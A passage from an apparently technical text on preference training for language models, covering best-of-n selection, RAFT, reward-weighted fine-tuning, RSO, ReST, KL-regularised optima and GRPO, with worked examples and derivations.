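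The benefit of picking the best of $n$ answers grows slowly with $n$. If an answer's score follows a normal distribution, the best of 4 answers is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above, and the best of 64 is 2.34 above. Each step requires generating four times as many answers but raises the score by less than the previous step.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

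A developer can avoid the recurring cost by training the policy to give the best-of-n answer at the first attempt. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT* (short for reward-ranked fine-tuning), did this as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 2,048 prompts.
2. Sample $K$ answers to each prompt from the current policy, with $K$ between 8 and 32.
3. Score the answers and keep the best one for each prompt.
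4. Fine-tune the current policy on the 2,048 kept answers, in two passes.
5. Return to step 1 with the new policy, until the average reward stops rising.

Many developers run only one round. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training, with no standard implementation. Llama 2's developers used it.

In step 3, the developer can also compare answers across prompts and keep either the highest-scoring answers in the whole batch or every answer that scores above a threshold. Lambert illustrates the difference with five prompts and four answers to each.

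| Prompt | Scores | Best for each prompt | Best five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

A threshold of 0.65 would keep the same answers as the last column, with two from prompt 3 and none from prompt 5. If the scores are comparable across prompts and prompt 5 is harder, the policy gets no training on the prompt where it performs worst. With a learned reward, the level of the scores on each prompt is arbitrary. Adding 0.3 to all four scores for prompt 5 would give it two of the five places and leave prompt 1 with none. Dong and colleagues therefore rank answers within each prompt, though they consider a global ranking more sample-efficient when scores can be compared across prompts.

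### Reward-weighted fine-tuning

Selection discards everything below the cut. Reward-weighted fine-tuning, which began in robotics as reward-weighted regression, keeps all the samples:

1. Sample $n$ answers to each prompt and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight $w_i = e^{r_i/\beta} \big/ \sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}$.
3. Fine-tune the policy on all the answers with these weights.

The coefficient β sets how sharply the weights favour high scores. The earlier weights for the four wine-stain answers, 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, used β = 1. At β = 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.002, which is close to selecting the best answer. At β = 2 they are 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10. As β grows, all four approach 0.25 and training just reproduces the current policy. A suitable β depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

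Step 2 divides by the sum for each prompt, which prevents arbitrary score differences between prompts from affecting the weights. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines a version of the loss that omits this division and uses $e^{r/\beta}$ directly as the weight. In that version, the recipe answers from the earlier example, which score an arbitrary 1 point higher than the tax answers, would get about 2.7 times the weight at β = 1.

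### Statistical rejection sampling

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. One samples from an easier distribution and keeps each sample with a suitable probability. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, applied this idea to language models and called the result RSO. Their target is the distribution

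$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which gives the best possible trade-off between the average score and β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For two answers that score 1.5 and 0.5 and are equally likely under the reference model, the target probabilities at β = 1 are 0.73 and 0.27. RSO approximates samples from this target in four steps:

1. Sample 64 candidate answers from the supervised fine-tuned model.
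2. Score each candidate. The reward model in this study compares two answers, so the researchers set every candidate against one randomly chosen answer and converted its predicted probability $p$ of winning into a score, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. A 73% chance of winning gives a score of 1.
3. For each candidate, draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and accept the candidate if $u < e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted.
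4. Remove the accepted candidates, recalculate $r_{\max}$, and repeat until there are eight.

At β = 1, the four wine-stain answers would have first-round acceptance probabilities of 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, in the same proportions as the exponential weights. On average, an answer therefore has about the same influence under either method, but RSO either includes it in full or leaves it out.

Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of trust in the reward model. As β approaches 0, only the highest-scoring candidate passes. This is best-of-n selection, which they criticise for relying on the reward model without restraint. If β is very large, every candidate passes. They tried values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for summarising Reddit posts, and 0.5 gave the best results according to the reward model itself.

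RSO doesn't simply imitate the accepted answers. It forms them into pairs, asks the reward model which answer in each pair is better, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\gamma \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \gamma \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ the loser and γ a scaling constant. This is the loss from DPO, and it does push the loser's probability down. It also seems to account for more of RSO's advantage over RAFT than the acceptance rule does. An AI judge preferred RAFT's summaries to the reference summaries 54% of the time, against 69% for the paired loss on ordinary samples and 72% for full RSO.

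### The weights on four answers

The table compares the weighting rules on the wine-stain answers. The RSO column covers only RSO's acceptance step, and the last column gives the weights a policy gradient would use with the group average as its baseline.

| Answer | Score | Best of four | All above 0.5 | Exponential, β = 1 | RSO acceptance probability, β = 1 | Score minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
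| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | +1.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.37 | +0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.5 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −1.5 |

Only the policy gradient directly lowers the probability of C and D, but the other rules can still reduce it a lot by raising the probability of A and B. Suppose a policy gives answers like A, B, C and D equally often and trains on a large exponentially weighted sample until its output matches the weights. Answers like D then fall from 25% of its output to 3%. This requires enough good samples to imitate.

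One drawback of lowering an answer's probability is that the update doesn't specify what should replace it. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) cites an observation by Tajwar and colleagues that the lost probability moves towards answers the policy already favours. This helps if those answers are good, but it does little to find new ones.

The policy gradient is also the only rule here that measures each answer against a baseline. If all four answers scored 1, subtracting the mean would give each a weight of zero and leave the policy unchanged. The exponential rule would give each answer a weight of 0.25, and best-of-four would break the tie and train on one answer at full weight. Both rules would make the policy more likely to repeat answers it happened to sample, even though the reward model scored all four equally.

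Best-of-n also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If the answers had scored 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1, A would still get a weight of 1 and the others 0, whereas the exponential weights would flatten to 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21. Dong and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a reward model with a badly calibrated scale can't distort the training set as long as it ranks the answers correctly. But a near-tie then counts as much as a clear win. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect, and *CPGD* (2025) treats that division as a weight on the whole prompt.

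All of these rules give every token in an answer the same weight. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) similarly criticizes reward-weighted regression for giving every intermediate step in a flow matching model the weight of the final result.

### Sampling again from the trained policy

One round of selection can only train the policy on the best answers it already produces. After training, its samples are better on average, and a new round can select from those.

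Gains compound over repeated rounds of selection and training. If a policy learned to reproduce its best-of-8 answers perfectly, the best of 8 new answers would be as good as the best of 64 from the original policy. Two rounds would take 16 samples per prompt instead of 64, and three rounds would match best-of-512 with 24. Exponential weights compound similarly. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* includes a theorem that, under ideal conditions, each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by the same exponential factor, so two rounds at β = 1 equal one round at β = 0.5. Real training falls short of this ideal. Errors in the reward model also compound, because an answer that it overrates gains probability in every round.

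Expert iteration is the general name for this cycle. It dates from 2017, when Anthony and colleagues combined a policy with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations step by step. Together they formed an "expert" that played better than the policy alone. The policy learned to imitate the expert, which made the next search stronger. With language models, the expert is often just the policy plus best-of-n selection. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) instead uses tree search for mathematics problems and guides it with a reward model that scores partial solutions.

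Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, separated sampling from training more sharply. They worked on machine translation with a learned reward:

1. Grow: sample many translations of each sentence from the current policy, score them, and add them to the original training data.
2. Improve: keep only the examples that score above a threshold and fine-tune the policy on them.
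3. Raise the threshold and repeat step 2 on the same dataset, with a lower learning rate.
4. After several Improve steps, return to step 1 with the latest policy.

The first threshold must exceed the dataset's average score. Rewards were scaled between 0 and 1, and the later thresholds rose as high as 0.99. Each increase improves the average quality of the training set but shrinks it, and language models quickly overfit small datasets, which is why the learning rate is lower. A single Grow step produced 16 million translations on one German–English task, so it made sense to reuse them for several rounds of training.

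*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplified this procedure for mathematics and programming problems. A verifier marks each answer right or wrong, so there is no threshold to raise, and each round has one sampling step and one training step. Every round also fine-tunes the original base model instead of continuing from the last policy. For programming, restarting and continuing gave similar results on the training task, but restarting did substantially better on a separate set of problems.

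Restarting is one way to limit drift, which matters because the supervised loss has no KL penalty. Gulcehre and colleagues instead keep the original data in the mixture. Dong and colleagues optionally apply the usual KL penalty to each answer's score before choosing the best.

Some hybrid methods select samples but don't train the model to imitate them. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to choose promising beginnings of answers, then samples new endings and trains on those with GRPO.

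### Choosing the samples

Generating more samples per prompt gives the model a better answer to imitate. Dong and colleagues raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter chat model from 0.77 to 2.18 with 8 samples per prompt, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32. Training also took fewer rounds with more samples, 10 to 12 with 16 or 32 compared with 15 to 18 with 8. But with more samples, the reward model is more likely to select an answer that it overrates, and the same reward model produced these scores.

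The temperature controls how varied the samples are. Values below 1 make likely tokens likelier, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. In Dong and colleagues' tests with 8 samples, the starting policy's best answers scored 3.41 on average at a temperature of 0.7 and 2.48 at 1.0. After training, the scores were almost equal (2.20 and 2.14), and the policy trained at 1.0 produced more varied text. They advise using the highest temperature that still produces sensible answers, with a larger group of samples to make up for the lower scores. They warn that the model may produce random symbols at still higher temperatures.

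Sampling at a low temperature reduces variety partly because training teaches the policy to match the sharpened distribution, even if selection has no effect. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. At a temperature of 0.7, the likelier token appears 88% of the time, and supervised training on those samples raises its probability at temperature 1 to 0.88. Another round at 0.7 raises it to 0.94.

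Duplicates have a similar effect. An answer that appears five times in the training set counts five times, so frequent answers become more frequent whatever their quality. RSO avoids this by never accepting the same answer twice. When a verifier selects the answers, easy problems are also overrepresented. Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. If they had kept every correct solution, a mathematics problem that the policy solves 90% of the time would have contributed about 29, and one that it solves 5% of the time would have contributed one or two. They kept at most 10 per problem, which reduces the ratio between these two problems from 18 to about 6. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* goes further by giving extra weight to correct answers on problems that the policy usually fails.

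A sample may also reach the correct answer by luck. An earlier method, STaR, gave the model the right answer as a hint on hard problems, and when Singh and colleagues tried this, they got many more solutions that had the correct result but faulty reasoning. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) addresses lucky guesses in a system where models can search for information or answer directly. Its method first finds sequences of actions that reliably earn high rewards, then picks the best sample that follows such a sequence.

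How often to resample depends on the task. Training on filtered answers maximises a lower bound on the expected reward, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that this bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from the model that supplied the data, which is a reason to resample. On mathematics problems, Singh and colleagues reached 41.9% accuracy after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples per problem. The gap is small, and they could not repeat the runs to measure random variation. On programming problems, a second round made test results worse. They suspected overfitting, because that dataset had only 2,342 problems, compared with 7,500 for mathematics.

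Whatever the settings, some of the improvement may come from the extra fine-tuning rather than the rewards. Lambert suggests checking this by training a second model on the same number of randomly chosen samples. If the model trained on the best answers does no better than the second, the reward model has not helped.

### Costs

Selection needs no critic, and its stages can run one after another. Under the earlier assumptions for 7-billion-parameter networks, its memory use therefore peaks at the 84 GB needed to fine-tune the policy, compared with 196 GB for PPO and 112 GB for GRPO with a KL penalty. Dong and colleagues saw this difference on eight GPUs with 48 GB each. RAFT trained the whole policy, but PPO ran out of memory until they restricted training to a small set of added parameters, and it could not fit a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

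Dong and colleagues' RAFT runs took 5 hours with 8 samples per prompt and 7 hours with 32, while the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours. The comparison depends on the software. They expected that PPO might not benefit from faster text-generation software, but OpenRLHF later used such software with PPO.

Selection also discards most of what it generates. With 32 samples per prompt, each RAFT round produces 65,536 answers and trains on 2,048 of them, so a full run generates roughly 650,000 to 790,000 answers. This is practical because generation doesn't have to wait for policy updates within a round, so the whole dataset can be split across as many machines as are available, whereas PPO has to finish one small batch before it can sample the next. In RSO, which samples only once, Liu and colleagues found that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of the total training time.

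Developers can also inspect a stored dataset before it affects the policy. In an early RAFT experiment, the reward model scored answers with emoji and the "#" symbol too highly, and the policy soon began inserting them at random. Dong and colleagues noticed that the variety of the selected answers had dropped sharply, and they cleaned or deleted the affected samples. Developers using PPO can read their samples too, but each batch usually changes the policy before anyone has looked at it.

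The selected answers can also train other models. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter model on answers selected from their 7-billion-parameter model, its average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.74. It reached only 0.21 when trained on its own selected answers.

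## Theory of what each method optimises

Fairly simple algebra gives the policy that each method would reach with unlimited samples and perfect optimisation. Most of the examples below use a prompt with three possible answers. The reference model gives a weak answer with probability 0.6, a fair one with probability 0.3 and a good one with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

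### The optimum of reward minus KL penalty

PPO for chat models tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Without the KL penalty, the best policy would give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that even a perfect reward model would lead to this collapse, because the expected reward includes no term for variety.

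To find the optimum with the penalty, write the reward as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and collect everything into one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator doesn't sum to one over all answers, but dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into a probability distribution:

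$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$. That divergence is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned this optimum in 2019 without deriving it. The proof comes from *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it and notes that the same mathematics justifies variational inference, a standard way to approximate a distribution that is hard to compute.

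In the example with β = 1, the reference probabilities times $e^{r}$ are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to 2.15. Dividing by this sum gives the three answers' optimal probabilities, 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The expected reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 at a divergence of 0.30 from the reference model. Lowering β to 0.5 would raise the good answer's probability to 0.66.

The penalty contains the policy's own probabilities, so differentiating it produces an extra term. Korbak and colleagues show that this term averages to zero, since the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the policy's own answers is zero. PPO can therefore leave the term out and treat the log-ratio to the reference model as an ordinary, fixed reward.

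### Two directions of divergence

Exponentially weighted supervised training has the same target. With many samples from the reference model, each weighted by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, the loss becomes

$$-\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z} \log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x) = \text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) + \text{constant}.$$

PPO's objective and the supervised loss both measure a divergence between the policy and the target distribution, but with the two distributions in opposite order. PPO's objective averages the mismatch over answers sampled from the policy, while the supervised loss averages it over answers sampled from the target. If the policy can represent the target exactly, both divergences reach zero when the policy equals the target, so the two methods have the same optimum.

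The two methods lead to different policies when the model can't represent the target distribution. Suppose a user asks what to put on a wine stain. The target gives "cold water" and "white vinegar" probabilities of 0.49 each, and the useless mixtures "cold vinegar" and "white water" 0.01 each, but the model can only choose the second word independently of the first.

The supervised loss is lowest when the model matches each word's overall frequency, so "cold" and "white" each come first half the time, and "water" and "vinegar" each come second half the time. All four combinations then have a probability of 0.25, and half the answers are the useless mixtures "cold vinegar" and "white water". PPO's objective penalises this heavily, because the policy often gives answers that the target rarely gives. The best policy under PPO's objective gives one good answer 95% of the time, a mixture about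 5% of the time, and the other good answer almost never. It can favour either "cold water" or "white vinegar", since both solutions are equally good.

A real language model conditions each word on the earlier ones, so it could easily represent this target. But one set of parameters has to fit the targets for a vast number of prompts, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley note that the target may lie outside what the model can represent. To the extent that it does, PPO should in theory lose variety, while weighted supervised training should keep more of it but produce some bad answers.

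The direction of the divergence doesn't determine whether a method trains on fresh samples or whether it can directly lower an answer's probability. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) samples a group of answers from the current policy, multiplies each answer's current probability by the exponential of its standardised score, and normalises over the group to get a target $q$. He proves that $q$ maximises the score minus a KL penalty among the sampled answers. The policy is then trained to match $q$ with a supervised loss, with its own probabilities $p$ also normalised over the group. The loss therefore pushes each answer's log-probability by $q - p$, which can be negative. If the four wine-stain answers that scored 2, 1, 0 and −1 start out equally likely, the pushes are +0.36, 0.00, −0.15 and −0.21.

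Kaddour tested this on a small transformer that had to reverse a string of ten tokens and earned a reward only for a perfect answer. The error rate was 7.4%, compared with 50.4% for GRPO and over 99% for an ordinary policy gradient that used the same kind of samples and standardised scores. A tiny model with an exact reward is very different from a chat model, but the result shows that fitting a target can affect performance independently of how fresh the samples are.

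### The best-of-n distribution

Best-of-n sampling leads to a different distribution. In the three-answer example, the best of two samples is the weak answer only if both samples are weak, which has a probability of 0.6² = 0.36. Both samples are weak or fair with a probability of 0.9² = 0.81, so the best is the fair answer with a probability of 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45. The remaining 0.19 goes to the good answer. In general,

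$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n,$$

where $F(y)$ is the probability that one sample from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive this formula on the assumptions that no two answers have the same reward and that the number of possible answers is finite.

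Best-of-two uses only the order of the scores, so it would still give the good answer a probability of 0.19 if the reward model had scored it 5 instead of 2. The same change would raise the answer's probability under the KL-regularised optimum at β = 1 from 0.34 to 0.91.

The divergence from the reference model depends mainly on $n$. Give each answer a percentile $u$, the share of reference answers that score below it. If every individual answer is very unlikely, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for reference samples, and for the best of $n$ it has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

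$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the last integral equals $-1/n$.

Researchers long quoted this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound and overstates the true value by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely answer. If that probability is one in a million, the error at $n = 64$ is less than 0.01 nats. The formula can be far too high when answers are short. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, but the formula gives 3.17 at $n = 64$ and keeps growing with $n$. In the three-answer example, best-of-two has a divergence of 0.12 and the formula gives 0.19.

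The table compares best-of-n with the KL-regularised optimum at the same divergence. Gains are in standard deviations of the reference model's scores, which are assumed to follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, the optimum raises the average score by $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$ standard deviations. The win rate is the chance that the best of $n$ outscores one new reference sample, which is $n/(n+1)$ because the highest of $n+1$ samples is equally likely to be any of them.

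| n | KL divergence | Win rate | Best-of-n gain | Optimal gain at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Best-of-n gets more than 90% of the highest possible gain in each row. It does even better in the three-answer example, where best-of-two has an expected reward of 0.83 and no policy with the same divergence can exceed 0.85.

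Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that a policy with nearly optimal reward must also be close to the optimal policy. If a policy stays within the allowed divergence and falls short of the optimal reward by ε, its divergence from the optimal policy is at most ε/β, where β is the coefficient that produces that optimum. For best-of-two, this bound is about 0.014 nats. They also prove that best-of-n and the KL-regularised optimum converge as answers get longer, but only if the model draws each token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the convergence result to models whose tokens depend on earlier ones. A judgement of helpfulness is rarely a sum of per-token scores, so neither convergence proof covers an ordinary reward model.

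Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model towards the best-of-n distribution by minimising $\text{KL}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi)$, the direction used in supervised learning. In theory, one round should therefore lose little reward compared with PPO at the same divergence. PPO can reach a larger divergence by lowering β, but the number of samples needed for a single round of selection grows exponentially with the divergence. Going from 3.17 to 6 nats would take about 1,100 samples per prompt instead of 64.

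### A lower bound on the expected reward

Supervised training on weighted samples also has a direct connection with the expected reward. Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the samples, and suppose that no reward is negative. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, give a short proof:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\, r\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[r\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi}{\mu}\right)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r \log \pi] + \text{constant}.$$

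The first step rewrites the average over the new policy as a weighted average over the old samples. The second uses the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, which holds for every positive $u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. The result is the objective of supervised training with each sample weighted by its reward. Increasing this objective therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward, and the bound is tight only where the policy still equals $\mu$.

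In the three-answer example, the bound and the true expected reward are both 0.5 at the reference model. At probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, the true expected reward is 1.06 but the bound is only 0.82. The bound is highest when each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times its reward, which gives probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. There, the true expected reward is 1.4 and the bound is 0.99.

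Further training on the same samples would leave the policy at that point, although a better policy exists. Sampling again replaces $\mu$ with the current policy, and the new bound equals the true reward at that policy. Any change to the policy that raises the new bound therefore raises the true reward above its current value. In the example, the second and third rounds bring the expected reward to 1.57 and 1.73, and further rounds take it towards 2.

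The level of the rewards affects how fast this works. The gain from a full round is the variance of the rewards divided by their mean. In the first round, this is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. If every score were 10 points higher, the variance would be the same but the gain would fall to 0.45/10.5 = 0.04. Since the level of a learned reward is arbitrary, raw scores make poor weights. Exponential weights normalised for each prompt avoid the problem, but the bound then applies to the expected value of $e^{r/\beta}$ instead of the expected reward. If the developer keeps every answer above a threshold, the bound applies to the share of answers that pass, so training does not favour an excellent answer over one that barely passes.

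Mukherjee and colleagues also tried subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. They report that this helped in practice, but it makes some weights negative and the proof no longer holds.

A tighter bound doesn't guarantee better training. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* analyses a method that multiplies the loss on each demonstration by the probability the policy gives it. The bound for this method is provably tighter than for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the policy concentrates on fewer and fewer examples and drifts from the base model. After training with this method on 10,000 medical questions, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 29.2% on medical tests, down from 31.4% before training. Adding a KL penalty towards the base model raised the average to 42.0%.

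### Negative weights on old samples

For a negative reward, the inequality in the proof reverses, so the weighted log-probability becomes an upper bound, and raising it does not necessarily raise the quantity it bounds.

Suppose an answer makes up 10% of an old batch and has a weight of −1. It contributes $-0.1 \log \pi$ to the objective, where $\pi$ is the answer's probability under the current model. This contribution is 0.23 when $\pi$ is 0.1, 0.46 at 0.01 and 0.69 at 0.001. Every tenfold reduction in $\pi$ adds 0.23, so the objective has no maximum. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can keep driving the model's parameters towards extreme values until its output degenerates.

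Fresh samples prevent this because the policy stops producing an answer as its probability falls, so the answer stops contributing to the updates. An old batch contains the answer at its original frequency, however unlikely it has become. The baseline doesn't affect the average gradient on fresh samples, but it does on old ones. Le Roux and colleagues show that subtracting a positive baseline pushes the policy away in general from the one that generated the batch, and that a negative baseline pulls it back.

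One remedy is to multiply each negative weight by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its old one, so the weight approaches zero as the answer becomes less likely. PPO also uses a ratio, and its clipping removes the gradient that lowers a token's probability once that probability has fallen far enough. Le Roux and colleagues propose TOPR, which applies the ratio only to wrong answers and caps it at 1, while correct answers keep their full supervised weight. They prove that TOPR's objective has an upper limit.

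One experiment compared TOPR with other methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The base model wrote 16 solutions to each training problem, and each method made one pass over these with no KL penalty. REINFORCE without any ratio improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions had no readable final answer. PPO made little progress because most samples soon fell outside the clipping range. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but clearly less accurate than TOPR, so the wrong solutions contained useful information, provided the update could use them safely. This setup was a much harsher test than normal PPO training, which discards each batch after a few passes.

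Selection and reward-weighted training have no negative weights, so they can safely reuse one large dataset for many updates. But they push the policy less strongly away from the one that generated the samples, and progress stops sooner.

### GRPO as filtered supervised training

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) go further in *RL in Name Only?*, arguing that reinforcement learning on language models, in the case of GRPO with a verifier, amounts to supervised training. They drop the KL penalty, assume that the probability ratios stay inside the clipping range, and use the fact that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. With rewards of 0 and 1, all correct answers to a question then share one positive weight and all wrong answers share one negative weight, so the update raises the log-probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones.

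Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. On fresh samples, training only on correct answers with a weight of 1 gives an average gradient of $\nabla p$. Training only on wrong answers with a weight of −1 gives the same average gradient, because the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer sum to one. Using both gives $2\nabla p$, and GRPO with a large group gives $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, ignoring its length adjustment. All four average gradients therefore point in the same direction on any one question, but the methods differ in how noisy their gradients are and in how much weight they give each question. GRPO multiplies $\nabla p$ by 2 at $p = 0.5$, the same as training on both correct and wrong answers, but by about 10 at $p = 0.01$.

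Samineni and colleagues compared these methods on GSM8K and on Countdown, where the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The table shows the accuracy of two Qwen 2.5 models after training.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Correct and wrong answers | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |
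| Correct answers only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Wrong answers only | 55.3% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |

Training on both correct and wrong answers came close to GRPO in three of the four columns. With two larger models, it also came within two percentage points of both GRPO and PPO on GSM8K. But this method is REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1, not supervised training in the usual sense, because it lowers the probability of wrong answers. Training on correct answers only is the better test of selection. It scored 3 to 18 points below GRPO in three columns and 6 points above it in the other. The published tables give no margins of error, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

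Training on wrong answers alone failed completely on Countdown, even though its average gradient is the same in theory. Both models initially got less than 0.1% of their Countdown answers right. When nearly every sample is wrong, lowering the probability of a few of them gives the model almost no information about what to write instead.

The argument also applies to fewer cases than its title suggests. A learned reward gives a range of scores, so there is no natural division into correct and wrong answers, and the size of each advantage matters. Training against one also depends more on the KL penalty, and PPO's critic breaks the assumption of equal credit. For chat models, the argument supports only the familiar point that a policy gradient is supervised training with weights that can be negative.

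### Finite samples, optimisation and reward errors

These results describe where the methods would end up under ideal conditions. With few samples, weighted training falls well short of its target. If a developer draws two samples per prompt in the three-answer example and weights them exponentially at β = 1, the average training distribution is 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16, compared with a target of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The main reason is that 81% of the pairs don't include the good answer, and weighting can't add an answer that wasn't sampled.

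PPO has the same difficulty with answers it never samples. Developers usually stop it after a fixed number of updates, whether or not it has reached the optimum, so the final policy depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their theory offers little help in choosing these settings.

For a chat model, the most important thing this theory leaves out is error in the reward. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies an answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before normalisation, so at β = 0.1, overrating an answer by one point multiplies its weight by about 22,000. Best-of-n can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference model, because the answer has only $n$ chances to be drawn. This difference remains when both methods have the same KL divergence from the reference model. At 1.84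 nats, with normally distributed scores, an answer five standard deviations above the mean becomes about 2,300 times as likely under the optimum, but only 16 times as likely under best-of-16. If such extreme scores are usually mistakes, a single round of selection is safer. Repeated rounds weaken this protection, since two rounds of best-of-16 can make an answer up to 256 times as likely.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley separate two ways training can fail: the target may not describe good behaviour, or the policy may not get close to the target. These failures can partly cancel out. If the reward model is badly wrong about the answers the target favours, a method that stops short of the target may produce better answers than one that reaches it.

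## Ablation studies of rewards, KL penalty and training settings

An ablation study changes one part of a training recipe, keeps the rest fixed and measures the effect. PPO needs such studies because the theory describes its optimum but gives little guidance on choosing the learning rate, batch size or reward scale. But these studies take a lot of compute. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), one PPO run with a 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. Researchers have therefore tested few settings on large models, and they often judge the results from training curves instead of human comparisons.

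### Summarising Reddit posts

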